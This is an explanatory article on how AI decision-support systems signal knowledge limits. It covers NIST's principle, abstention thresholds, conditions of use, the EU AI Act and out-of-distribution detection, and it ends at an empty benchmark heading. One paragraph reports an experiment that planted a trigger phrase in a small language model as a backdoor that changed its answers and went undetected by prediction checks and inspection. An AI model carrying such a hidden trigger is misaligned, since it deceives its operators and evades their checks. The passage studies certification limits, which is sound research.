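# Knowledge limits in AI decision support: signalling low-confidence outputs and when a system should not be used

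## What a knowledge limit is and where the requirement comes from

An AI system for decision support gives its operator an answer, such as a label for an image or a statement that two voice recordings match, and the operator makes the decision. Every such system has knowledge limits. Some cases fall outside the conditions engineers designed and tested it for. In others, the input is of the right kind but the answer is too uncertain to act on. If the system presents its answers to these cases in the same form as its good answers, the operator cannot tell them apart. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, made recognizing such cases one of its four principles for explainable AI, meaning AI that gives reasons for its results.

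*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both limits with a system that identifies bird species in photographs. A user may submit a picture of an apple, which is outside the system's domain. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution because the data used for training and testing contain nothing of its kind. A suitable output is a message that the picture contains no bird. A user may also submit a picture of a bird that is too blurry for anyone to name the species. This input is within the domain, but the confidence of the most likely answer falls below an internal threshold. The system can then report that it found a bird but that the image quality is too low to identify it.

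The division between the two types is less clear than the two pictures suggest. In comments on a draft, submitted on behalf of the defence contractor Leidos, Boggs (2020) objected that the blurred bird shows a lack of information in the picture, while a true knowledge limit would be a sharp picture of a species that the system never learned. That case is harder for the system than the apple, because an unknown finch looks much like the known ones, and the system may well misidentify it with high confidence. Haga and Vickers (2020), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, asked what literature supported a division into two types. The final text keeps both the division and the blurred bird but cites no literature to support the division.

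A system may also be unable to detect its own knowledge limits. Hadjimichael (2020), in *MITRE Response to NIST Call for Comments*, pointed out that a system trained only on bird species has no category for "not a bird" and will find a bird in any picture. Given a picture of an apple, a classifier that divides a total probability of 1 among 200 species must still assign all of it to birds, and one species may receive most of it if the apple's colour and outline resemble that species more than the rest. Hadjimichael also considered a system that gives every species a low probability. He argued that the principle adds nothing in this case because the low probabilities are already a warning to the user.

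The Future of Life Institute (2020), a non-profit organisation, answers that last point in a comment. A single score combines several kinds of uncertainty, so a user cannot tell from a low score whether an input lies close to the border between two species that the system knows well or far from everything in its training data. To produce the helpful messages in NIST's example, a system therefore needs components that a plain classifier lacks, such as a check for non-birds and a measure of image quality.

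### Scores, thresholds and the option of not answering

Most of these systems calculate a number before they give an answer. In a classifier, it is usually a confidence score, which is meant to show how likely the answer is to be correct. (Calibration is how closely these scores match actual accuracy, for example whether answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.) In a system that compares two faces or two voices, the number measures how well the samples agree. *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics* (Phillips and Przybocki, 2020) describes the usual rule for speaker recognition, which is to declare a match if the score exceeds a threshold that someone set beforehand.

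Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 70. Two recordings of different people score 75, so the system declares a match, which is a false match. Two recordings of the same person score 65, so the system declares a non-match, which is a false non-match. A threshold of 80 would prevent this false match, but it would turn every same-person pair that scores between 70 and 80 into a false non-match. As long as the scores of same-person and different-person pairs overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors.

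With abstention, the developer sets two thresholds, say 60 and 80, and the system gives no decision for scores between them. Phillips and Przybocki propose such "no-decision ranges" for poor recordings, for recordings with too little speech, and for callers who yell, cry or laugh when the system is designed for ordinary speech. Referral may follow, in which the case goes to a human who can examine the samples, ask for better ones or leave the question open.

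An abstention differs from a non-match, but an interface can easily hide the difference. In one of Phillips and Przybocki's examples, a bank's voice login returns only TRUE or FALSE. FALSE may mean that the voices differ, that the account is locked, or that the system could not reach the server. A bank customer can try again, but an investigator who mistakes a failed comparison for a non-match may rule out the right suspect.

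### How "or" became "and"

A February 2020 paper by Phillips and Przybocki, both at NIST, contains an early version of the principle. A system may produce decisions only "under the conditions it was designed and tested". Their example is a face recognition system built for frontal faces. Given two faces at an angle, the software can still calculate a similarity, but under the principle it should make no comparison and should alert the operators. This definition does not involve confidence, which comes up only in the remark about no-decision ranges.

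Confidence entered the definition on 18 August 2020, when Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)*, put a version for all kinds of AI out for public comment. ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems* (2020) reprinted the opening pages. There a system may operate if the conditions match its design "or when the system reaches a sufficient confidence" in the answer. The final report of September 2021 has "and" in place of "or". One word changes the outcome for half of the possible cases:

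| Input to the bird classifier | Within design conditions? | Confidence sufficient? | Draft: "or" | Final: "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp picture of a known species | Yes | Yes | Answer | Answer |
| Blurred picture of a known species | Yes | No | Answer | No answer |
| Apple that scores high for some species | No | Yes | Answer | No answer |
| Apple that scores low for every species | No | No | No answer | No answer |

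Read literally, the draft allowed a system to answer for the blurred bird because it is a bird, and for the apple whenever the classifier was confident. NIST can hardly have meant this. Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020) reports that the draft also said a system with insufficient confidence "should not supply a decision to the user". A slip of logic would explain the wording. The reasons for refusing are joined by "or" (the input is outside the conditions, or the confidence is too low), so the rule for answering must join its requirements with "and".

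Tsuei (2020), a graduate student at UCLA who also worked at the aerospace company Northrop Grumman, asked NIST for this change, especially for safety-critical systems. She wrote that machine learning assumes new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. A system may do well on other data by coincidence, but she argued that this calls for extra testing, just as an aircraft maker must do extra tests before using a commercial part in a way its designers did not intend. NIST's comments page lists more than fifty submissions and does not credit the change to hers.

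Hadjimichael observed that many systems work successfully in ways their designers never intended. The stricter wording, with "and", excludes those uses along with the dangerous ones. Tsuei's aircraft comparison suggests that they could be recovered by testing the system under the new conditions and adding those conditions to the approved ones if it passes. High confidence alone is not enough to approve new conditions, because the score comes from the same model whose fitness for them is in doubt.

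The word "tested" appears in the February 2020 wording but not in the draft or the final definition, which refer only to design. The longer explanation in the final report refers to cases for which the system was not "designed or approved". A developer can design a camera system for use at night without measuring how it performs in the dark. The February 2020 wording would rule out that use until someone had tested it, but the final definition, on its face, would not.

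### Three decisions that the principle runs together

The phrase "only operates under conditions" covers three decisions, which different people take at different times and on different evidence.

An organisation decides whether to rule out a system for a task by looking at test results and what it knows about its own staff and inputs, ideally before any case arrives. No single score is enough to make that decision. For example, a bank whose customers mostly call over bad lines might conclude that voice login is unsuitable for its telephone service.

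Refusing a single input only makes sense if the system is already in use and generally suitable. A person or a piece of software checks the input and finds that it falls outside the conditions, for example because a face is in profile or a caller is laughing. The input can then be refused without running the comparison.

A system withholds a single uncertain answer after calculating it. The input was acceptable and the system produced a score, but it is too low or falls in the no-decision range.

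Problems arise when an organisation uses one of these in place of another. Raising the threshold does not make a system suitable for the wrong task, since its scores may mean little there. A document listing the approved uses will not prevent the system from processing a photograph of an apple that somebody uploads by mistake. Google (2020) argued in its comment that a general account of a system's design, limitations and appropriate uses, such as a model card (a short standard document about a model), can in some cases inform decisions better than explanations of single outputs. This is convincing for decisions about whether to adopt a system, but an operator cannot learn from a model card that a particular photograph is too blurred.

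Responsibility divides along similar lines. Omaar and Castro (2020), of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, accused NIST of confusing the developers who create a system with the organisations that deploy it. They wrote that developers cannot foresee every use, and that what counts as harm in consumer finance is quite different from what counts as harm in healthcare. In their view, only the deploying organisation can verify that the conditions hold and that the confidence is sufficient. They are largely right about whether to use a system at all and how much confidence a given use requires. Their argument is weaker for single inputs, because the developer knows what the training data contained and decides whether the operator sees a confidence score, and an operator without that information can verify little.

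### Whether this belongs to explainability

NIST's other three principles concern explanations themselves. The first, Explanation, is that a system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. The second, Meaningful, is that the intended audience can understand those reasons. The third, Explanation Accuracy, is that the reasons correctly reflect how the system arrived at its output, whether or not the output is right.

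Phillips and colleagues say they added Knowledge Limits to this list because the other principles implicitly assume that the system is working within its scope. For example, a clear and faithful explanation of why an apple resembles a robin would be useless. They also point out that the message that no bird was found is "both an answer and an explanation". The Future of Life Institute called Knowledge Limits perhaps the most important of the four principles and said that other discussions of explainable AI often neglect it.

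Several commenters on the draft thought the knowledge limits principle did not belong among principles of explainability. Hadjimichael argued that it requires a system to govern its own use, rather than describing a property of an explanation. Omaar and Castro argued that NIST had confused explainability with accountability. Two simple cases support these objections. A classifier that returns no label for either the apple or the blurred bird stays within its knowledge limits but explains nothing. Another classifier labels the apple a robin and accurately reports which patches of red produced the label, so it meets the principles on explanation while violating the one on knowledge limits. Engineers therefore have to build and test the two properties separately, since either can occur without the other.

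The introduction to NIST's final report states that the principles "do not pertain to the system's usage during deployment". The corresponding paragraph of the draft, as ComplexDiscovery reprinted it, has no such sentence. The statement fits awkwardly with the knowledge limits principle, which is about when a system operates, since deployment is when a system meets inputs it was not designed for. The two are compatible if the principle asks developers to build systems that can detect and declare their limits, and leaves it to others to regulate what an organisation then does. On that reading, NIST offers a design goal but doesn't give a police force or hospital a rule for when to stop using a system.

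Even the design goal is ambiguous. Hadjimichael noticed that one part of the draft required a system to enforce its limits, while another required it only to express them. A system that enforces a limit withholds the answer, whereas one that expresses a limit may still show the answer with a warning. The final report still restricts the system's operation in its definition but has the system express its limits in its concluding section.

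NIST is partly right to treat knowledge limits as part of explainability. A refusal that gives its reason is a useful explanation, and people need to know that a system is within its limits before its other explanations are worth reading. But explainability does not cover the whole requirement. Phillips and colleagues address their principles, which are proposals without legal force, to systems "that are intended or required to be explainable", and they accept that some systems need no explanations. Those systems can still receive inputs they were not designed to handle.

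The report also gives no way to test the principle. It reviews ways to measure whether explanations are meaningful and accurate, but leaves out knowledge limits on the grounds that known work on the subject was limited. The Future of Life Institute suggested looking under other names, such as out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty quantification, where a good deal of research already existed.

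### How well people know their own limits

Phillips and colleagues also asked whether humans meet the four principles, to set a baseline for machines. They reviewed the psychological literature and found mixed evidence on whether people recognize their knowledge limits. Most people misjudge their ability relative to others, which is known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, and people, including experts, are poor at predicting their own accuracy. In a study of face perception, participants' estimates of their performance were numerically unreliable but did vary with the difficulty of the task.

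People are better at judging their individual decisions. They can tell whether a particular decision was correct at a rate above chance, though this ability is sometimes weak. They often know that they have made an error before anyone tells them. An eyewitness's confidence predicts accuracy if questioning has not contaminated the memory and not too much time has passed since the event.

This baseline is open to doubt. Haga and Vickers complained that the draft mixed research on novices with research on experts and never justified using humans as a benchmark. The Future of Life Institute worried that readers would take human performance for an acceptable standard. Phillips himself said in NIST's news release on the draft that he did not think anyone yet knew the right benchmarks for explainability. The findings are still useful when a case is referred to a person. An examiner's doubt about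 a particular pair of faces is somewhat informative, but his opinion of his own skill at comparing faces is much less so. To find out how good he is, an organisation has to test him on pairs whose answers it already knows.

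## Stating the conditions of use and stopping use when they fail

An organisation that wants to rely on software has to test it on cases with known answers, as it would test an examiner, and record the circumstances of the tests. Those circumstances become the conditions of use, meaning the tasks, inputs, users and settings for which the software has been tested and approved. These conditions matter because a model with no errors can still do harm. Phillips and colleagues, drawing on guidance from the US Federal Reserve, say that "model risk" comes mainly from errors in the model itself and from using a model incorrectly or beyond its knowledge limits.

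### From a task to a tested range

Suppose a hospital is considering software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The supplier must first name the task and the users. The description "moves X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's queue" specifies the output, who receives it and what that person does next, while "reads chest X-rays" is too broad to test. The same software would need a different test if junior doctors used it at night to decide whether to send patients home, because no radiologist would then catch its misses.

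The supplier then lists the factors that could change the accuracy, such as the model of X-ray machine, the patient's age and weight, and the exposure of the image. Hospital staff can add factors that an engineer may not know about, such as an old portable machine used on the night shift. The supplier tests the software across the range of each factor and publishes the ranges with the error rates. Anything untested stays outside the conditions of use, even if there is no particular reason to expect failure there. Once the software is in use, the hospital monitors whether its patients and machines still fall within the published ranges and whether the error rates hold. If either check fails, the hospital suspends use.

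*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by staff at the company Scale AI, turns several of these steps into a formal procedure for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. An organisation specifies one workflow, a reliability target and possible rules for when a human reviews the agent's work. The evaluators run the agent on sample cases, choose the cheapest rule that reaches the target, and check that rule on held-back cases. If no rule reaches the target, the agent does not qualify for that workflow.

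They tested this with 16 agents and 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases on its own and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. The conditions of use can therefore include a required amount of human review, which depends on more than the system's accuracy. The target is modest, since it allows failure in 24% of audits. The qualification assumes that later cases come from the same population as the sample, so it lapses if the hospital starts to audit a different kind of patient.

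### Formats for writing the conditions down

The shortest format is an intended-use statement, a few sentences describing what a product is for, who should use it and on whom. Medical device makers routinely write them. A hospital can use one to check whether its plan is permitted, but the statement usually contains little about how accuracy varies among permitted uses. For example, "adult chest X-rays" covers both a healthy thirty-year-old standing at a fixed machine and a ninety-year-old lying in bed.

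A model card adds test results, often broken down by group or condition, and uses that the developer advises against. Phillips and colleagues class it as a declarative explanation because its content is fixed in advance and the reader cannot query it. A radiologist who wants the error rate for elderly patients on portable machines will find it only if the developer chose to report that combination. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) states that model cards describe where a model should work but contain no guarantee and no rule for what happens at the boundary.

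Engineers of automated vehicles use a stricter format, the operational design domain. It lists the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as road types, speeds, weather and times of day. One system might work only on motorways, below 60 km/h and in dry weather. When the car is about to leave its domain, the system hands control to the driver in good time or, if there is no driver, brings the car to a safe stop.

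This last format is the best model for deciding when to stop, because it sets limits that someone can check and specifies what happens when they are not met. It only partly carries over to decision support, because a condition such as "the patient was too ill to hold still" is harder to measure than a car's speed. Shakhovska and colleagues propose something similar for AI in general, a machine-readable certificate attached to each output. It would record whether current conditions are inside, outside or on the boundary of the approved region, and whether the system should answer, abstain, refer the case or fall back on a simpler method.

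### Why separate ranges are not enough

Documents in any of these formats tend to list factors one at a time. A model card might report that the X-ray software works for patients up to 90 years old, for patients weighing up to 150 kg, on portable machines and on underexposed images. Each statement can be true even if only that factor was unusual in the tests behind it. In a hospital, these factors occur together. Staff X-ray a very ill patient in bed with a portable machine, and the image is more likely to be poor.

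Testing every combination of conditions takes many diagnosed images. If each of the four factors (machine, age band, weight band and exposure) has five levels, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations. A supplier with 10,000 diagnosed images, spread evenly, has 16 for each combination. If the true error rate in one combination is *p*, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^16, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 17%. So even if the software makes no errors on the 16 images, the 95% upper bound on its error rate for that combination is about 17%.

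The table shows how the bound grows as the supplier divides the 10,000 images into smaller groups, assuming the software makes no errors on them.

| Images divided by | Groups | Images per group | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| One factor | 5 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Two factors | 25 | 400 | 0.75% |
| Three factors | 125 | 80 | 3.7% |
| All four factors | 625 | 16 | 17% |

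The supplier could truthfully advertise an upper bound of 0.03% on the overall error rate. For a heavy, elderly patient with an underexposed image from a portable machine, the same data rule out only error rates above 17%. If the software were wrong one time in ten for a particular combination of conditions, it would still have about a 19% chance of passing all 16 tests of that combination. To lower the bound to 1% for every combination, the supplier would need 299 error-free tests of each, or 186,875 in all.

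Even this is optimistic, because real images cluster in the common combinations and leave others nearly empty. Missed diagnoses are even harder to measure. If 5% of the images show a collapsed lung, a group of 16 contains fewer than one such image on average. About 275 of the 625 combinations would contain no such images, so the tests could not measure how often the software misses a collapsed lung in those combinations.

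The supplier can narrow the conditions to, say, three machines and four levels of exposure, which leaves 300 combinations. Spreading 10,000 images over these gives about 33 each and a bound of about 9%. The hospital can also count the combinations that occur among its own patients and ask for tests of those, since a few dozen may account for most of its work. Assuming that the effects of the factors simply add up would avoid testing every combination, because 17 numbers would then describe the whole grid (a baseline, plus four steps for each of four factors). The risk is that a poor image and a heavy patient together impair the software's performance far more than the two separate effects would suggest.

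### An experiment on combined stresses

Shakhovska and colleagues tested whether such effects are additive. They expected two stresses together to do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. They define a "competence envelope" as the set of operating conditions in which a system passes two checks, one on its predictions and one on its explanations.

Their main data were 30,066 messages that eleven Telegram channels reporting on war posted between January and June 2026. A simple text classifier had to predict from the wording alone whether readers would forward a message often or seldom. The researchers repeated the test with 36,642 Reddit posts about climate from 2017 to 2023, this time predicting high or low engagement.

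For the prediction check, they used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels and is designed to include the right one at a chosen rate. They aimed for 90% and accepted 88%. For the explanation check, they recorded how much weight the classifier gave to each fragment of text and measured how far this pattern had moved from a reference pattern, with zero meaning no change. They accepted values up to 0.20.

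The checks failed under different conditions. With 2,400 training messages, the share of label sets that included the right answer fell from 93% in January to 82% in May as the news changed, but the amount of training data hardly affected this share. The explanation pattern shifted by 0.13 with 4,000 training messages and by 0.33 with only 300, and the passage of time hardly affected the size of the shift. A classifier trained on 300 messages therefore passed the prediction check, at 91%, but failed the explanation check. The checks behaved the same way on the Reddit posts.

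The researchers then combined scarce training data with wrong labels and fitted this formula to the results:

error = e₀ + aσ + bρ + cσρ

Here σ is the scarcity of data and ρ is the share of wrong labels. A positive *c* would mean that the two stresses together do more harm than the sum of their separate harms. The estimate was −0.03 for Telegram (95% interval −0.07 to 0.01), −0.03 for Reddit (−0.07 to −0.00) and 0.03 for a set of breast cancer data (−0.10 to 0.13). The effects on prediction error were nearly additive, and the researchers report that the strongest form of their hypothesis failed. The envelope still shrank under combined stress, because a system has to pass both checks and the second stress can make it fail the check it would otherwise have passed.

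This is limited support for the additive shortcut. Scarce data and wrong labels are faults in training, so they don't vary from one hospital patient to the next. The estimates of *c* cover only two of the four stresses and leave out change over time, which is closer to what happens when conditions of use fail. The envelope shrinks partly by definition, because the region where a system passes two checks can never be larger than the region where it passes one. A changed explanation can still be accurate, since the weights in this simple classifier account exactly for every output, however few messages it learned from. But tests of accuracy did not reveal the change, so a supplier who shows operators the reasons for an answer would also have to test whether those reasons stay stable across the range.

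The paper also proves that measures of accuracy and calibration cannot distinguish between two models if their only difference is that one gives weight to an input that is zero in every test case. Both models make the same predictions in testing, so they get the same scores. In a synthetic demonstration, the accuracy of the model that used the input fell to 0.41 once the input became active, while the other model's accuracy stayed at 0.82. In a hospital, the input might be a mark that one make of machine prints on its images, if the test set contained no images from that make.

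Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifiers must inspect how a model reaches its answers, but their experiment with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, shows a limit of inspection. They trained the model to react to a planted phrase, which then changed its answers in nearly every case. Neither the prediction check nor the inspection detected this, because both used inputs without the phrase. Inspection is a useful addition to tests under the new conditions, but it does not replace them.

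### Monitoring use and suspending it

Conditions of use can change without anyone intending it, as when a hospital replaces a machine, a supplier updates the software, or a ward closes and the mix of patients shifts. The Telegram classifier's error rate rose from 13% in January to 35% within months, and the Reddit classifier's rose from 15% in 2019 to 35% in 2023. A tested range therefore needs a date, and how long it stays valid depends on the subject. Even when the subject changes very little, as with human lungs, a new X-ray machine can alter every image at once.

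To measure the error rate directly, someone needs the right answers, and these often come late or never. Shakhovska and colleagues built a monitor that does without them. It combines the change in the inputs, the change in the explanation pattern and the uncertainty of the predictions. They compared its ranking of time periods with the ranking by true error, where a correlation of 1 means the same order, and obtained 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit. The Telegram data span only six months and the Reddit data seven years, so one or two periods in a different order would change these figures considerably. A warning from such a monitor is a good reason to test the system on fresh cases, but its silence is poor evidence that the system is still accurate. (Software that checks each input as it arrives does a different job, since a gradual shift can consist of inputs that look normal one by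 one.)

It helps to decide in advance when to stop using a system. Suppose the published error rate is 1%, radiologists re-read 300 random images a month, and the hospital stops using the software if they find ten or more errors. If the error rate had not changed, they would find that many by chance in about one month in a thousand. If it had risen to 5%, the hospital would stop using the software after the first month's check more than nine times out of ten. Re-reading fewer images would save the radiologists time but would cause more false alarms or miss more real changes.

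A suspension can be partial. If only the new machine causes errors, the hospital can stop using the software on that machine's images and keep using it on the rest. Shakhovska and colleagues propose that an organisation find out which stress caused the failure, then recalibrate the system, retrain it or collect new labelled cases. They propose resuming use only when the system passes both checks again. The hospital would therefore need to test the software on images from the new machine, even if the supplier says the machine closely resembles the old one.

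### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires parts of this practice for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI used in law enforcement, employment and credit assessment, and in some regulated products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use it.

Article 13, as reproduced on the website RGPD, requires providers to supply instructions for use containing "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that deployers can understand. INNOQ's plain-language summary, *Article 13*, lists the contents as the system's characteristics, limitations, performance and remaining risks. It is hard to be both concise and complete about a system with 625 combinations of conditions. A provider could give operators a page of firm limits and give the full results to the staff who decide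 whether to buy.

Article 14 of the European Commission's text requires that the person overseeing the system be able to decide not to use it in any particular situation, to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Article 26, in the European Commission's text of May 2026, sets out deployers' duties. They must use and monitor the system according to its instructions. As far as they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use, though police forces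 need not disclose sensitive operational data. Deployers who search recorded images for a suspect's face or other biometric features generally need authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court, and must stop at once if it is refused.

The duty to suspend use applies only to risks that arise even when the deployer follows the instructions. A hospital that runs the X-ray software on an untested machine, contrary to the instructions, is already breaching the separate duty to follow them. It has to return to the tested conditions whether or not it has noticed any harm. The hospital's obligations therefore depend on how complete the instructions are. If they don't specify the type of machine, the hospital can change machines without breaching them, and has to stop only once it has reason to suspect a risk.

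None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. According to the National Law Review, the articles will apply to stand-alone uses such as law enforcement and employment from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

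High-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the relevant date get further relief, because the rules apply to them only once their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A police force could thus use an existing system until then without a duty under Article 26 to suspend it, and a private employer could do so for longer if the design stays the same. This gives suppliers some reason to sell before the relevant date and to put off redesigns afterwards, including those that would make a system safer.

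### Who can stop a system, and who wants to

The radiologist is often the first to notice that the X-ray software has become unreliable. She can ignore its output for one patient but probably cannot switch it off for the hospital. A manager can switch it off, but may have cut the night shift because the software sorts the queue. The supplier may know of similar failures elsewhere, but it loses revenue if customers stop using the software. Phillips and colleagues point out that describing a system's limits can expose its inner workings, which also gives the supplier a reason to keep its descriptions vague. A regulator can order a stop but depends largely on the other parties to report problems.

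Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the competence, training, authority and support they need, but lets deployers decide how to organise the work. A hospital could plausibly comply by letting radiologists override individual results but allowing only its board to suspend the software. An interviewee in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warned that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. The warning is especially relevant here because an overseer who keeps correcting individual cases can hide the fact that the system should not be running.

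The drawbacks of stopping also appear before the benefits. When the hospital suspends the software, the queue gets longer the same day, but nobody sees the errors this prevents or gets credit for preventing them. Chatrath and colleagues' procedure creates a similar incentive, since it selects the cheapest form of oversight that meets the target. This is sensible while conditions hold but leaves little margin when they worsen.

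A written threshold helps because the hospital agrees to it before anyone is under pressure. The person who applies it should not be responsible for waiting times and should be able to suspend use first and explain later. The hospital also has to keep enough radiologists to manage without the software. If it has let them go, it can still suspend use, but doing so may endanger more patients than leaving the software on.

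### Do narrow conditions protect vendors?

Some people will object that stated conditions mainly protect whoever writes them. A supplier can limit its X-ray software to well-exposed images of standing adults on three named machines, while knowing that hospitals will run it on everyone and pay the same fee for every image. When the software misses a collapsed lung in a bedridden patient, the supplier can say that the hospital broke the instructions. The Act can shift still more duties to users, because a deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes on the obligations of a provider under Article 25, as quoted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

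Wide conditions without tests would be worse than narrow ones, because the provider would be assuring the hospital that the software works for bedridden patients when nobody knows whether it does. Narrow conditions at least allow a buyer to see that a product does not fit and to refuse it. Providers also cannot ignore use outside the conditions, because Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a hospital will use the software on X-rays of patients who cannot stand.

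The strength of this reply depends on whether anyone counts how many images meet the conditions. A hospital that finds only 60% of last year's images meet them can negotiate a lower price, demand further tests or look for another supplier. Without such a count, use spreads beyond the stated limits without anyone noticing. The objection is strongest against a supplier whose instructions are narrow but whose software accepts every image without a warning. Image files from X-ray machines normally record the make and model, so the supplier could have the software refuse images from untested machines at almost no cost except lost sales.

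## Detecting inputs that fall outside the conditions of use

Refusing images from untested machines is about the simplest check software can make on an input. A fuller check by the X-ray software would first read the file for facts such as the make of machine and the patient's age, then measure the quality of the image. Next it would calculate a novelty score, which measures how much the image differs from the training images, and compare it with a threshold. The software would then accept the image, prompt the radiographer to take a better one, or refer the case to a radiologist without suggesting a diagnosis.

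The right response depends on which check failed. A radiographer can retake an underexposed image in a minute while the patient is still there. Retaking the image does not help if the machine is untested or the patient is a child, so those cases should go straight to a radiologist. Checks on the file and on quality can run before the prediction, but many novelty scores use numbers that the classifier produces as it works, so the software may have to withhold an answer it has already calculated.

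### Checks on the file and the image

A file check takes little computation and can find errors that are invisible in the image. If someone files an X-ray under the wrong patient, the image looks normal, but the date of birth in the file may not match the hospital's record. The check depends on complete and accurate entries, so the software should treat an empty field as a failure.

Some quality checks are simple measurements. A large share of nearly black or white pixels indicates poor exposure, and small differences between neighbouring pixels indicate blur. Developers can also train a second classifier on images that experts have labelled usable or unusable, which helps with faults that are hard to put into a formula.

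Developers should base the quality threshold on the main system's errors. They can sort the test images by quality and find the level below which the error rate becomes unacceptable. That level depends on the task, since a slightly blurred X-ray may clearly show a fully collapsed lung but hide a small pocket of air. A threshold based only on what experts find readable could reject images that the system handles well and accept others that it misreads.

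No quality check will stop a sharp, well-exposed X-ray of a knee.

### Novelty scores

The usual rule is to accept an input *x* if its score *s*(*x*) is at least a threshold τ and flag it otherwise (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026, *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*). Developers typically choose τ so that about 95% of valid inputs pass. Detection methods differ in how they calculate *s*(*x*).

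**Highest class probability.** Early methods used the classifier's own output. A classifier gives each class *k* a raw score *z*ₖ and converts the raw scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),  *s*(*x*) = maxₖ *p*ₖ

Suppose the classes are collapsed lung, pneumonia and neither, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Raw scores of −6, −7 and −8 give the same probabilities, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. An image with little evidence for any class can therefore get as high a probability as one with strong evidence. Some later methods use the highest raw score instead, which preserves this difference. Neither method helps if the knee image gets a high raw score for one class.

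This method also flags valid images, because a low top probability may only mean that the diagnosis is hard. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that larger models and more data do not fix this confusion of uncertainty with being out-of-distribution.

**Distance from the training data.** Before a neural network classifies an image, it converts the image into a list of numbers called features, written φ(*x*). Developers can calculate the average features μ_c of each class *c* and a matrix Σ that records how the features vary, separately and together. The Mahalanobis distance uses both:

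*d*(*x*, *c*) = (φ(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(*x*) − μ_c),  *s*(*x*) = −min_c *d*(*x*, *c*)

Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to differences that are common in the training data. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 100, an image 3 units from the average on the first feature has a distance of 3²/1 = 9. An image 10 units from the average on the second has a distance of 10²/100 = 1, because differences of that size are common for that feature.

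A simpler nearest-neighbour score is minus the distance from φ(*x*) to the features of the *k*-th closest training image. It does not assume that each class forms a single compact cloud, but the software has to store features from the training images and search them for each new input.

Both distance scores can miss an unfamiliar image if the network has discarded the details that make it unfamiliar, since training encourages a network to discard details that don't help with its task. One layer of the network may keep details that another loses. Krumpl and colleagues found that the most useful layers were early ones for some medical images, middle ones for others and late ones for everyday photographs. Distance scores can also flag valid but rare inputs, such as images of a patient with unusual anatomy. The scores require access to the network's internals, which vendors of closed models and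 some regulated devices do not give, as Shakhovska and colleagues point out. A hospital with such a product depends on the supplier to build the score in.

**Density and reconstruction error.** A density model estimates how probable an image is, given the training images, and uses *s*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*). A reconstruction method compresses the image into a few numbers, rebuilds it as *x̂*, and measures what went wrong:

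*s*(*x*) = −‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

A model trained to reconstruct chest images should reconstruct a knee image badly, but the error is summed over the whole image. An unfamiliar object of 20 × 20 pixels covers only 0.04% of a 1,000 × 1,000 image, so ordinary noise elsewhere can easily outweigh its contribution to the error. A nearly blank image may also be easy to reconstruct, even if the training data contained none. Li and colleagues conclude that density models have fundamental limitations of their own.

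Krumpl and colleagues combine two of these approaches in a method called PRISM. It joins features from several layers and finds the main directions in which they vary across the training data. It then multiplies the Mahalanobis distance along those directions by the reconstruction error, which is the part of the features that the main directions cannot reproduce. Because the two are multiplied, a value close to zero for either one can hide a large value for the other.

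### Inputs that look normal

The most dangerous inputs differ from the training data only in a small way that affects the answer. Suppose the maker of an X-ray machine installs new noise reduction. The images look cleaner, but the filter sometimes erases the thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung. The quality check may well rate these images higher than before. The classifier assigns a high probability to "healthy", the features lie among those of healthy patients, and the smooth image is easy to reconstruct. All the scores can therefore be normal on the images where the software now misses the disease. A file check would catch the change if the file recorded the machine's software version and the supplier had listed the tested versions.

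The novelty score can also rise when the diagnosis is unaffected, for example when a hospital starts printing a new label in the corner of every image. Shakhovska and colleagues note that a detector of unusual inputs does not measure how reliable the prediction is. A hospital has to measure that separately, by checking the software's answers on a sample of the flagged images.

### Benchmark results

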